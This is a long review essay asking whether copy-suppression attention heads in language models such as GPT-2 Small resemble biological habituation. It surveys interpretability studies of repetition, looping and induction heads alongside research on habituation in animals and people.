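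Related statements in the context raised the right answer's logit, while irrelevant statements and random words lowered it slightly in every model except the instruction-tuned Llama. A related statement can make the question clearer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about the language of Russia.

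Contextual entrainment is compatible with copy suppression. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small acts mainly on words that earlier layers strongly predict, and a word with a probability of one in 10,000 may barely trigger such a head. The measured rise is also a net figure, so suppression could have partly offset a larger rise. GPT-2 XL, where Gupta and colleagues measured standing suppression on the names task, had the smallest rise of the five models. But it differs from the Llama models in size, vocabulary and training data, any of which could explain the gap.

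### The heads behind the rise

To find the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, Niu and colleagues gave each of its 1,024 heads an on-off switch. They used gradient descent to find settings that lowered the distracting word's logit relative to the right answer's while turning off as few heads as possible. The method selected 30 to 110 heads, depending on the kind of fact. They call these entrainment heads.

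For questions about capital cities, there were 36 such heads. In the intact model, the context raised the wrong city's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 and its average rank among all tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads turned off, the same context raised the logit only from 7.87 to 8.01. Turning them off lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by no more than about three percentage points.

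This search could not have found suppressing heads. It was designed to lower the distracting word's logit, and turning off a head that suppresses the word would raise that logit, so the search would leave such a head on. Niu and colleagues didn't measure suppression separately, so their results don't show how much of it occurs alongside entrainment.

### When a repeated word is informative

How likely a repeat is also depends on what information it adds. "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France" sounds redundant by itself, but less so if each "France" belongs to a different plan. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) tested this on people and 12 language models.

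Some participants read that Lucas would move to France or Germany when young, or to Italy or France when older. They then completed his answer about which places were possible: "I will relocate to France or Germany or Italy or". The first country was repeated by 72.3% of them, compared with 28.2% after a sentence that listed the three countries and mentioned one of them twice. Most models with more than about 400 million parameters were also more likely to repeat the first country after the passage about Lucas than after the simple list. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, tended to repeat the most recent country after a simple list, as in "Germany or Germany".

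In Llama 2 7B, Boguraev and colleagues studied nine heads that earlier work had identified as the most important for induction. These heads attended strongly to the second mention of the country in the opening sentence when the repeat was informative, but not after a simple list. A model could therefore avoid a redundant repeat by having its copying heads attend elsewhere, without lowering any logit. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small have a similar effect, directing the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

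The researchers describe this as suppressing the copy mechanism, but they measured only where induction heads attend. They didn't ablate those heads on these sentences, or examine L26H28, the head McDougall and colleagues identified as the clearest copy suppressor in Llama 2 7B.

### People and GPT-2 reading the same passage twice

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared people with GPT-2 Small on longer repeats. They took five passages of 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each passage two to four times in a row. One hundred participants saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and participants typed the word they expected next, with the previous ten words in view.

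People's predictions gradually became more accurate with each presentation. GPT-2's were about as accurate as people's on the first presentation and nearly perfect after that. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy on each word was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) gives this near-perfect memory for earlier words as one of two reasons large models' predictions increasingly diverge from human ones.

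Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to induction-like attention, which first becomes strong in the sixth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Counting from zero, this is layer 5, which contains two of the induction heads that Stolfo and colleagues blocked in their work on entropy neurons. Vaidya and colleagues made the model's memory fade by adding a bias to each attention score in that layer. For a token k positions back, the bias was

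α · k^(−exp(β))

where α sets the bias's strength and β how quickly it fades with distance. They fitted both numbers for each head to human answers on one passage and tested the result on the other four. On later presentations the model's accuracy moved much closer to people's, although its predictions on the first presentation became slightly less human. The change also made the model worse at predicting other text.

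The study didn't look for copy-suppression heads, and its measure of attention couldn't have distinguished them from induction heads. During a repeated passage, both kinds of head attend to the earlier copy of the word that is due next, so Vaidya and colleagues would have counted both as induction heads.

### Two ways into a loop

Each token a model generates becomes part of the context for the next, so a small preference for repetition can grow into a loop in which the model produces the same phrase over and over. Loops are most common with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

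Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied loops in three Pythia models and concluded that they don't all have the same cause. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue greedily, and it fell into a loop 82% of the time. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only the looping phrase, written twice. Both prompts led to the same output, but the first loop arose from ordinary text while the second continued a pattern already in the prompt.

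In loops that arose from ordinary text, the model's confidence was high from the first cycle. In the other loops, it started low and rose sharply once the context contained two full copies of the repeated text. In both cases, the probability of the next token in the loop increased as the loop continued.

Mahaut and Franzon then estimated how much each head promoted the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads, L4H4 and L9H9, promoted continuation both in loops from ordinary text and in loops from repeated phrases. In ordinary text, many other heads also contributed a little, and none opposed the loop significantly. Several heads opposed it when the loop came from repeated phrases, and their number and strength grew with each cycle.

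Those opposing heads are the closest thing to a measurement of suppression in any of these studies of loops. Mahaut and Franzon say their exact role is uncertain, and there are two reasons for caution:

- As in Yu's work on capital cities, the score is a difference between two tokens, so a head could get a negative score just by promoting the token that breaks the loop.
- The researchers didn't read each head's output directly through the unembedding matrix. They first trained a transformation to make that output match the model's final prediction. Such a transformation can reverse a vector's direction, so a head that lowers the repeated token might appear to favour it.

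Direct logit attribution on the same loops would avoid both problems. If the opposing heads do lower the repeated token's logit, their growing strength would resemble habituation. The model's overall response is still the opposite of habituation, since the repeated token becomes more likely with each cycle.

### Do copying heads take over?

Wang, Yin and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually produced too many copies, and the excess grew sharply with the number requested.

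To see which heads were responsible in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers measured how much each head influenced the repeated token's logit. They classed the top 2% as induction heads and calculated those heads' share of the total:

τ = Σ |influence of induction heads| / Σ |influence of all heads|

This share rose sharply while the model was repeating a token and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions. The entropy of the model's predictions also fell faster when τ was at least 0.65. Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude that induction heads dominate the output and keep other heads from contributing to it.

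The formula uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of each head's influence. A head that strongly opposes the repeat adds to the total just as one that supports it does. The share could therefore rise because copying heads become stronger, opposing heads become weaker, or both. The theoretical argument for falling entropy doesn't resolve this either, since it assumes that entropy was at its maximum one step earlier, when the model would have assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary.

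As a remedy, they divided the induction heads' output by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. This divisor reaches about 4.6 by the 100th token. They say the model then accurately followed requests for up to 512 repeats, but a table in the paper appears to show only about 119 repeats when 512 were requested. Weakening the heads clearly reduces runaway repetition, but it probably does not restore the model's control over the number of repeats.

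### Repetition neurons and a puzzling rebound

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) compared induction heads with repetition neurons, which become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. To find these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, they collected 1,000 texts in which the model repeated itself. They then measured how much each neuron's average activation changed between the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. The neurons with the largest increases were mostly in the last layers.

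Ablating repetition neurons in the last fifth of the network reduced repetition by up to 40% but also damaged the model's ability to recognise patterns from examples, such as the one in "XHXH". With ten examples in the prompt, removing 250 of these late neurons cut the share of patterned items the model identified by 38 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the middle layers lowered that share by no more than 7 points and still reduced repetition, so Doan and colleagues recommend intervening in the middle layers.

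Higher activation during repetition doesn't prove that a neuron promotes repetition. Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small becomes more active on repeated text but makes the model's predictions less certain, and a neuron like that could easily appear on a list of repetition neurons. The ablation shows that the group as a whole supports repetition, but some neurons in it may oppose repetition.

Doan and colleagues found that removing the 3% of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced repetition, but removing more made it increase again. They infer that only a small set of heads is responsible. However, they deliberately ignored whether each head makes the token it attends to more or less likely, and the anti-induction heads that Olsson and colleagues discovered also have high prefix-matching scores. Removing more heads may have removed some that suppress repetition, which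 would help explain the increase. This is only a guess, since the study didn't measure suppression. Removing random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, so general damage to the model has some effect too.

In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small, ablating the six strongest induction heads made the model's output more repetitive within short stretches of text, the opposite of what the induction-head account predicts. Ablating other heads made almost no difference. The increase in repetition was largest with about four heads removed, and a smaller increase appeared in GPT-2 Medium.

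The two results may be compatible. Doan and colleagues removed heads just as a loop began, when those heads were probably sustaining it. The GPT-2 experiment removed them during ordinary generation, where they may help the model draw on a wider range of earlier material. Removing them could also weaken the model's suppression of repetition, because both L10H7 and neuron 2378 respond to the output of copying heads. The experiment measured neither component, so this explanation is also conjecture.

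### Loops in reasoning models

Loops have become a practical problem again in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems likely to cause loops, including square roots to hundreds of digits and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the problems, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their thinking modes. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

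Loops that repeated digits affected every kind of model. Reasoning models were the main ones to repeat whole statements, and they often began these loops by restating the same ideas in different words. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state detected 64% to 76% of the statement loops before any text repeated, typically about 40 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the answers that didn't loop.

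Once a loop began, the entropy of the model's predictions dropped towards zero, and its internal states became almost identical from one cycle to the next. Most of its attention went to the start of the text and the last 128 tokens. Duan and colleagues argue that this pattern sustains the loop, because the recent tokens just repeat the same phrase. They didn't test this by changing the attention, and their measurements don't show whether the heads attending to the repeated phrase make its tokens more or less likely.

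### How errors in learning can cause loops

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, looked for the cause of looping in training. They tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest at different temperatures. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so raising it makes less likely tokens more common, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. At zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on answers from a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B, looped 30% of the time, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had learned perfectly would loop no more often than its teacher, so the difference suggests errors in learning.

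One such error can occur when the right next step is hard to identify. Suppose the training text restarts with probability p and otherwise takes the right step. If the model can't distinguish the right step from n − 1 others, it gives each of the n steps a probability of

(1 − p) / n

If the probability of restarting is p = 0.3 and the remaining probability is split evenly among n = 5 forward steps, each forward step has a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding then restarts every time, although the training text moved forward 70% of the time. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a small transformer they trained to find paths through a graph.

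Another experiment used the same graph without the hard step. The network had to choose among five branches and start again whenever it picked a wrong one. In training, all five were equally likely on every attempt, but the network learned to give some branches slightly higher probabilities, and these differences persisted from one attempt to the next. Under greedy decoding, it therefore returned to the most probable branch about 12 times on average and solved only 44% of the problems.

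The researchers then changed the training examples so that branches already visited were slightly less likely to be chosen again. A network trained on these examples never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and solved every problem. A transformer can therefore learn to avoid repetition from a mild tendency in its training data. Pipis and colleagues didn't look for the components responsible, but a small network like this would be a good place to test whether training produces suppressing heads.

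They also found that training can teach a model to continue loops. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the network's confidence in continuing kept rising once it had begun to repeat. Without those examples, its confidence stayed roughly constant.

### Do suppressing heads fail in loops?

The idea that loops happen because suppressing heads fail is a conjecture. Of these researchers, only Mahaut and Franzon looked for heads that oppose a loop, and nobody has tracked what a known copy-suppression head does during one.

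The heads might be working normally and still have no visible effect. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and a head subtracts 2 from the repeated token's logit. If that logit starts 1 above the other, the repeated token's probability falls from 73% to 27%. If it starts 10 above, as it might after many repetitions, the probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.97%.

Weaker suppression might also be the correct response to repetition. In human-written text, a phrase that has already appeared five times in a row may well appear a sixth time, so a head that improves calibration should suppress it less.

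A direct test would be to let GPT-2 Small generate text until it loops and measure how much L10H7 lowers the repeated token's logit in each cycle. Removing the head would then show whether loops start sooner.

### When a model cannot keep repeating

Models can also fail in the opposite way. When asked to repeat a single word, some do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this switch to how models identify the start of a text, rather than to a response wearing out.

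The first token normally receives far more attention than its content justifies, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2 7B, the sink forms in two steps:

1. Heads in the first layer attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and this marks it as the first.
2. A few neurons in the next layer detect the mark and add very large values to that token's residual stream. Heads in later layers then attend to it strongly.

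A long run of one word disrupts the first step. Attention weights add up to one, so each new copy leaves less for the text before the run. For illustration, suppose that before normalization the earlier text has a combined weight of 200 and each copy has a weight of 1. The earlier text gets 95% of the attention after 10 copies, 50% after 200 and 17% after 1,000. Eventually almost all of the head's attention goes to the repeated word, much as it would if that word stood alone at the start. The neurons then respond to the copies as if they were first tokens, and later heads attend to them far too strongly.

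The number of copies needed was about 450 in the first Llama 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the neurons greatly reduced the abnormal values, which shows that the neurons help cause them. However, the first layer worked this way only in Llama 2, and even there some words, such as "dust", never produced the effect.

Yona and colleagues didn't measure suppressing heads, so they can't rule out that such heads contribute to the switch. But their explanation doesn't require any component to lower the repeated word's logit. The first-layer heads resemble L1H5 in GPT-2 Small, which also avoids attending to identical tokens, and the failure begins when almost all the tokens they can attend to are identical.

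## What habituation is and how it is tested

Habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, is one of the simplest forms of learning. For example, a cat turns its head towards a ringing bell, but if the bell rings over and over, the cat turns less often and less far.

Ignoring a harmless stimulus saves effort. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when touched. Closed leaflets interfere with photosynthesis, and the plant reopens them during rain even though drops keep hitting it. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when disturbed, which interrupts its feeding, but it stops contracting if a mild disturbance keeps recurring.

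### The hallmarks

Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added long-term habituation. The table paraphrases the revised wording as quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019).

| Hallmark | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Decrement | The response falls with repetition until it levels off. |
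| 2. Spontaneous recovery | The response at least partly recovers when the stimulus stops. |
| 3. Potentiation | After several rounds of habituation and recovery, the response falls faster or further. |
| 4. Frequency sensitivity | More frequent stimulation makes the response fall faster or further, and recover faster afterwards. |
| 5. Intensity sensitivity | The response to a weak stimulus falls faster or further than the response to a strong one. |
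| 6. Accumulation | Stimulation can still have effects after the response levels off, such as delaying recovery. |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | The fall is at least partly confined to the repeated stimulus. |
| 8. Dishabituation | A different stimulus restores the response to the original one. |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | Repeating the different stimulus weakens its restoring effect. |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Some of the change lasts for hours, days or weeks. |

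The 2009 revision also broadened the first item. In the 1966 version, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces, the response usually falls exponentially. The revision also allows a linear fall, or a rise before the fall.

The most useful hallmarks for judging a copy-suppression head are decrement, recovery, sensitivity to frequency and intensity, stimulus specificity and dishabituation. The head's response depends on the model's predictions as well as on repetition. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) argue in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* that only decrement and recovery are necessary for habituation. Only some habituating systems show the other hallmarks.

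Smart and colleagues write the two necessary hallmarks as conditions on a series of responses to a regular stimulus. If y[k] is the peak response to stimulus k, then:

- Decrement means that y[k+1] ≤ y[k] for every k, with a strict fall over at least the first few stimuli.
- Recovery means that, after some number m of omitted stimuli, y[k+m+1] > y[k].

They caution that turning verbal descriptions into mathematics loses some of the meaning, and that other versions are possible.

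Neither condition requires a brain. *Stentor* meets both, and so does a circuit built from a capacitor, a resistor and diodes. But some devices that seem to habituate fail the second condition. Nickel oxide responded less to repeated pulses of hydrogen, but didn't recover during the experiment unless researchers applied ozone. When other researchers stimulated it electrically, it recovered by itself. So whether a material habituates can depend on the stimulus.

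### A minimal habituating system

Smart and colleagues looked for the simplest system that meets both conditions and found that it needs only two parts. One is a fading memory, a quantity that rises with each stimulus and decays between stimuli. The other is a nonlinear readout, which makes the response smaller when the memory is larger. In continuous time, one version is

dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + x)

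where u is the stimulus, x the memory and y the response. The constant β sets how much a stimulus adds to the memory, and α sets how quickly the memory fades.

The same idea works in discrete steps. Let the memory x start at zero, and let the response to a stimulus be 1/(1 + x). After a stimulus, x becomes (x + 1)/2. After a pause of one step, it becomes x/2.

| Event | Memory before | Response | Memory after |
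|---|---|---|---|
| First stimulus | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Second stimulus | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Third stimulus | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Fourth stimulus | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Three pauses | 0.94 | – | 0.12 |
| Fifth stimulus | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The response falls from 1 to 0.53 over four stimuli and recovers to 0.90 after three pauses. If the stimuli had continued without a break, the response would have levelled off at 0.5. With a pause after every stimulus, the first four responses would have been 1, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.75, so more frequent stimulation produces a larger fall.

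This system doesn't meet every hallmark of habituation. Its memory halves with each pause, regardless of earlier stimulation, so frequent stimulation doesn't speed up recovery. Smart and colleagues solve this by connecting two units in series, the first with a fast memory and the second with a slow one. Frequent stimuli keep the first unit's output small, so the second unit's slow memory builds up less and the system recovers sooner.

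Intensity also has the wrong effect. The response to a stronger stimulus should fall proportionally less, but here it falls more. Suppose a stimulus has strength u, the response is u/(1 + x), and each stimulus changes the memory x to (x + u)/2. With repeated stimuli of strength 1, the response falls from 1 to 0.5, half its original size. With strength 2, it falls from 2 to 0.67, a third of its original size. A gate that limits how much strong stimuli add to the memory corrects this. If the memory receives 2u/(1 + u²) instead of u, a stimulus of strength 2 counts as only 0.8, and the response settles at 1.11, or 56% of its original size.

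Stimulus specificity requires separate memories for different stimuli, and dishabituation requires a way for a second stimulus to weaken the memory of the first. A system can therefore habituate in the minimal sense without either mechanism.

The readout has to be nonlinear if the response can't be negative. In a linear time-invariant system, the response to two stimuli is the sum of the responses to each, and delaying a stimulus only delays its response. Suppose a stimulus produces a response of 1 immediately and 0.3 a step later. If the same stimulus arrives again at that later step, it adds a response of 1 to the remaining 0.3, for a total of 1.3. The remainder can't be negative, so the second response can never be smaller than the first.

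This argument fails for quantities that can be negative. A heavily damped mass on a spring is a linear system, but if someone pushes it repeatedly, its peak velocity falls from one push to the next because the mass moves backwards between pushes.

The memory can also record past responses instead of past stimuli. *Information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues, 2023) models a system in which each response adds to a slowly changing memory, which then inhibits the receptor. The system's gain in information about its surroundings was greatest when it habituated moderately. Stronger habituation reduced the gain, so a larger fall in response isn't necessarily better.

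Smart and colleagues also describe a study that fitted a three-parameter version of their system to 1,050 responses from each of more than a hundred fruit flies. The flies jumped when the light briefly went out, and jumped less often as this was repeated. The model captured much of the pattern in individual flies, but the fit doesn't show that the model's memory variable corresponds to anything specific in a fly's nervous system.

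### How habituation differs from adaptation and fatigue

Biologists who study cell signalling say a system shows "perfect adaptation" when its output returns to its original level after a lasting change in its input, however large the change. Habituation concerns how responses change on the way to the final level, and Smart and colleagues show that a system can have either property without the other.

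The mass on a spring adapts perfectly if its velocity is the output. Under a constant push, it moves until the spring balances the push, and then its velocity returns to zero. But with little damping it swings back and forth, so repeated pushes can produce peaks that rise as well as fall. The discrete example habituates but does not adapt perfectly, because its response to constant stimulation settles at 0.5 for a stimulus of strength 1 and 0.67 for strength 2.

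"Adaptation" can also mean sensory adaptation, in which a sense organ becomes less sensitive. This and muscle fatigue are the two main alternatives that researchers have to rule out before they call a falling response habituation. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia article, explains how to do this for the cat:

- To rule out sensory adaptation, record electrical activity at the first synapse in the brain's auditory pathway. The bell still produces as much activity there as it did at first.
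- To rule out muscle fatigue, present a different stimulus that normally produces an equally large head turn. The cat still turns its head fully.

Recovery alone can't rule out fatigue. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* treats reversibility as the condition that distinguishes habituation from fatigue, but a tired muscle also recovers with rest. If a muscle tired and recovered in a regular way, it could even meet the two conditions that Smart and colleagues consider necessary. Stimulus specificity is better evidence of habituation, since a tired muscle should respond weakly to any stimulus.

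Dishabituation is also useful evidence, though its cause is disputed. If a mouse runs past the cat, the cat may turn towards the bell the next time it rings. Groves and Thompson proposed in their 1970 dual-process theory that the mouse makes the cat more alert, which is called sensitization, while the habituation itself remains. Steiner and Barry disagree in *The mechanism of dishabituation* (2014). They had earlier measured the skin's electrical activity as people listened to tones, and found dishabituation that didn't depend on sensitization, at least for tones that meant nothing to the listener. In *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* (2006), Poon and Young suggest a compromise in which dishabituation is sensitization that acts only when habituation is present.

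### Weakened pathways

The simplest explanation for habituation is that repeated use weakens the pathway between stimulus and response. The classic example is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when touched. In standard models of this kind of habituation, activity depletes resources at the synapse, and this depletion acts as a memory that fades as the resources recover between stimuli.

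Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, built this mechanism into a robot, using an equation that Stanley proposed in 1976:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y is the strength of a synapse, y₀ its original strength and S the stimulus. The constants τ and α control how quickly the strength changes and how strongly it returns to y₀. The robot sorted its sonar readings into groups, each with its own synapse. A group's synapse weakened each time a reading fell into that group.

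The robot's total novelty signal fell from 9.17 on its first run along ten metres of corridor to 0.30 on its sixth run along the same stretch. When the researchers opened a door, the signal rose to 1.44, with a burst at the doorway. Weakening a pathway can therefore produce stimulus specificity if different stimuli use different pathways. But the researchers had switched off recovery for unused synapses, so in these experiments the robot met the first necessary condition and not the second.

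### Comparison with a prediction

Another explanation is that the nervous system learns what to expect and responds mainly to what it didn't expect. Sokolov developed this idea to explain orienting responses like the cat's head turn. In his theory, the brain builds a model of recent stimuli and compares each new stimulus with it. The brain triggers the response if the stimulus doesn't match the model and inhibits it if it does.

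Wagner's theory, which dates from the 1970s, replaces this comparison with priming: a stimulus has less effect if short-term memory already contains a representation of it. In the later quantitative version that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated, many small elements represent each stimulus, and each element is inactive, active or refractory. A stimulus can activate only inactive elements. In their main example, the process runs as follows:

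1. A brief stimulus activates 80% of the elements, which produces the response.
2. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements become refractory, and 2% of the refractory ones become inactive again.
3. After 32 moments, about half of the elements are still refractory, so the same stimulus activates only about half as many as before.

This part of the theory resembles the idea of a weakened pathway, because recent use leaves fewer elements available. In the predictive part, a place where a stimulus often occurs becomes associated with it and makes some of its elements refractory before it arrives. The response is then weak even after a long break, but it should return in a new place.

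Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, illustrate this with a ticking clock that its owner no longer notices in the bedroom but can't ignore when sleeping on the sofa. They also describe an experiment that tested the idea without changing the place. On the first day, a flashing distractor gradually stopped capturing people's attention during a visual task. On the second, one group did the task without the distractor and the other took the day off. On the third, the distractor captured attention again in the first group but not in the second. Both groups had gone equally long without seeing it, so recovery over time can't explain the difference. Doing the task without the distractor seems to have weakened the association between the task and the distractor.

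Other results are mixed. Rats that have stopped pausing their drinking when they hear a sound can start pausing again in a new place, but their startle response to sounds doesn't show this effect. Two studies of people's skin responses also found no effect of context. A new place can also make an animal more responsive to everything. In one experiment, rats that had stopped turning towards a flashing light turned towards it again in a new place, but not if they had already had time to get used to the place. Pathway weakening and prediction may therefore each explain some responses, even in the same animal.

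### Does the brain respond less because it expects repeats?

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about what causes repetition suppression, the fall in brain activity when a stimulus repeats. Neurons may be temporarily less responsive after they have just responded, or the brain may expect the repeat, which would reduce prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what it received.

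To separate these explanations, Summerfield, Trittschuh and colleagues varied how likely repeats were (*Neural repetition suppression reflects fulfilled perceptual expectations*, 2008). They showed people pictures of faces and used brain scans to measure activity in an area that responds strongly to faces. In some blocks 75% of trials were repeats, and in others 25%. Suppression was weaker in the blocks where repeats were rare. If it came only from neurons becoming less responsive, a repeat should have had the same effect in both kinds of block. The review *Repetition suppression* (2016) reports that later studies found the same pattern with tones, shapes, voices, objects and touch.

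Expectation doesn't seem to explain all of the suppression, though. Pajani and colleagues (2017), in *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area*, first exposed people to pairs of faces in which one face predicted the other. Predictable faces then produced less activity than unpredictable ones. But repeated faces reduced activity even when the repeat was surprising, which should not have happened if repetition suppression came entirely from expectation.

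The timing also suggests two processes. *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding* (2016) describes a study of magnetic signals from the brain in which repeating a sound had its strongest effect 40 to 60 milliseconds after the sound began. Expecting the sound had an effect at 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the two effects interacted only after that. The review favors the interpretation that the early effect reflects a simpler kind of expectation, based on which sound usually follows which. This would preserve the prediction account, but it also makes that account harder to distinguish from one in which neurons become less responsive.

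Not every study finds an effect of expectation. Song, Sommer and Maurer, in *Discrete repetition effects for visual words compared to faces and animals*, varied how likely repeats were while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Repetition changed the brain's response to words, faces and animals, but the likelihood of a repeat didn't alter that effect.

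## Does copy suppression meet the criteria for habituation?

Something could be an analogue of habituation because it does the same job, shows the same pattern of responses or works by the same mechanism, and it can do one of these without the others. Earplugs do part of the job by helping a sleeper ignore a ticking clock, but they don't show the pattern, because they muffle the first tick as much as the thousandth. A circuit with a capacitor and diodes shows the pattern, but it has none of the synapses that weaken when a sea slug habituates.

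Copy suppression and habituation have different functions. Habituation saves an animal effort, whereas a transformer does the same arithmetic whether or not a word is a repeat, and L10H7 has to attend to the earlier word to suppress it. The head's measured benefit is a lower loss. The two are loosely similar in that both favor something new, since lowering the probability of " love" raises that of " war", but any component that lowers the probability of a wrong prediction has this effect.

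The mechanism also looks different from the simplest biological one, in which a synapse weakens with use. A language model's weights stay fixed as it reads. In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that later units opposed a neuron more strongly when their input weights aligned more closely with its output weights. The rank correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across four models. This suggests that the weights largely set the strength of opposition in advance, although the task was different from copying.

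Fixed weights don't rule out habituation. The minimal system that Smart and colleagues describe also has fixed constants, and it keeps its history in a separate variable. A transformer could similarly use the text it has read as its history. The most useful question is therefore whether copy suppression shows the pattern expected of habituation, and the answer depends on what we measure.

### Stimulus, response and memory in a transformer

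The natural choice of stimulus is an occurrence of a word in the text. Time since the stimulus has to be measured in tokens, because a pause between two tokens doesn't change what the model computes. Withholding the stimulus therefore means giving the model text without that word. The memory is the set of keys and values that each head has computed for earlier positions, which don't change while those positions stay in the context.

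The response is harder to choose. There are at least three candidates:

| Response | Sign of habituation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word in the final output | It falls as the word recurs | It usually rises, but can fall later in a new sentence |
| Share of the copying signal that survives suppression | It falls as the word recurs | Unmeasured |
| Size of the internal activity at the word | It falls as the word recurs | One informal test found falls in some layers and a rise in another |

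With the first choice, most evidence is against habituation, since a single mention tends to raise a word's logit and loops make the word even more likely. The second choice suits L10H7 best. Suppose copying heads add 5 to a word's logit and L10H7 subtracts 1.8, so 64% of the addition survives. If 64% still survives at the tenth repeat, the head is suppressing the word but the response isn't habituating. Habituation would require the surviving share to fall with repetition, as the corresponding factor 1/(1 + x) does in the minimal system when the memory x builds up.

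Treating the amount of suppression as the response would be misleading, because suppression corresponds to inhibition in an animal's nervous system. During habituation, suppression should grow as the response it acts on shrinks.

### The ten hallmarks

The table applies the hallmarks to L10H7, with the surviving share of the copying signal as the response.

| Hallmark | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
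| 1. Decrement | Unmeasured | No test varies the number of occurrences at a fixed strength of prediction |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | Unmeasured, and doubtful | The head has no known memory that fades |
| 3. Potentiation | Unmeasured | No test alternates series of repeats with breaks |
| 4. Frequency sensitivity | Unmeasured | No test varies the spacing |
| 5. Intensity sensitivity | Unmeasured, with indirect evidence against it | Stronger predictions draw more attention and so more suppression |
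| 6. Accumulation | Unmeasured | No test continues after suppression levels off |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | Supported | The head mainly lowers the word it attends to and its close relatives |
| 8. Dishabituation | Unmeasured | No test interrupts a series with a different stimulus |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | Unmeasured | It requires the previous hallmark |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Contradicted | Nothing the head computes outlasts the context |

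The evidence for specificity comes from the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary text. Its suppression often spreads between forms of a word, such as from " prisons" to " prison", but the hallmark only requires the decline in response to be partly confined to the repeated stimulus. Without a declining response, specificity is much weaker evidence of habituation than it is in animals. For example, a fixed repetition penalty in software is also specific to particular words, but it doesn't habituate.

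The closest evidence on intensity comes from an experiment in which McDougall and colleagues changed the strength of a prediction without changing the text. They copied the residual stream just before a negative head, added a scaled version of the output of the name mover L9H9, and used the altered copy only to compute the head's query. The more of this output they added, the more the head attended to the correct name. The same happened when they added only the component along that name's unembedding direction.

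A habituating response should fall proportionally less for a strong stimulus than for a weak one. Strong and weak predictions lose the same share if suppression grows in proportion to the prediction, and strong predictions lose a larger share if it grows faster. Neither pattern fits habituation, but the experiment didn't repeat the name, so it couldn't measure how the share changes over a series of repetitions.

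### What happens as the count rises

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) tested repetition most directly, by measuring the output of whole models. (This is a different Wang from the one who studied the names task.) It covered 13 models, 11 that predict the next token and two that fill in a blank. Each prompt began with one word repeated up to 30 times. The model then had to predict either what came right after the repeated words or the word that completed a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

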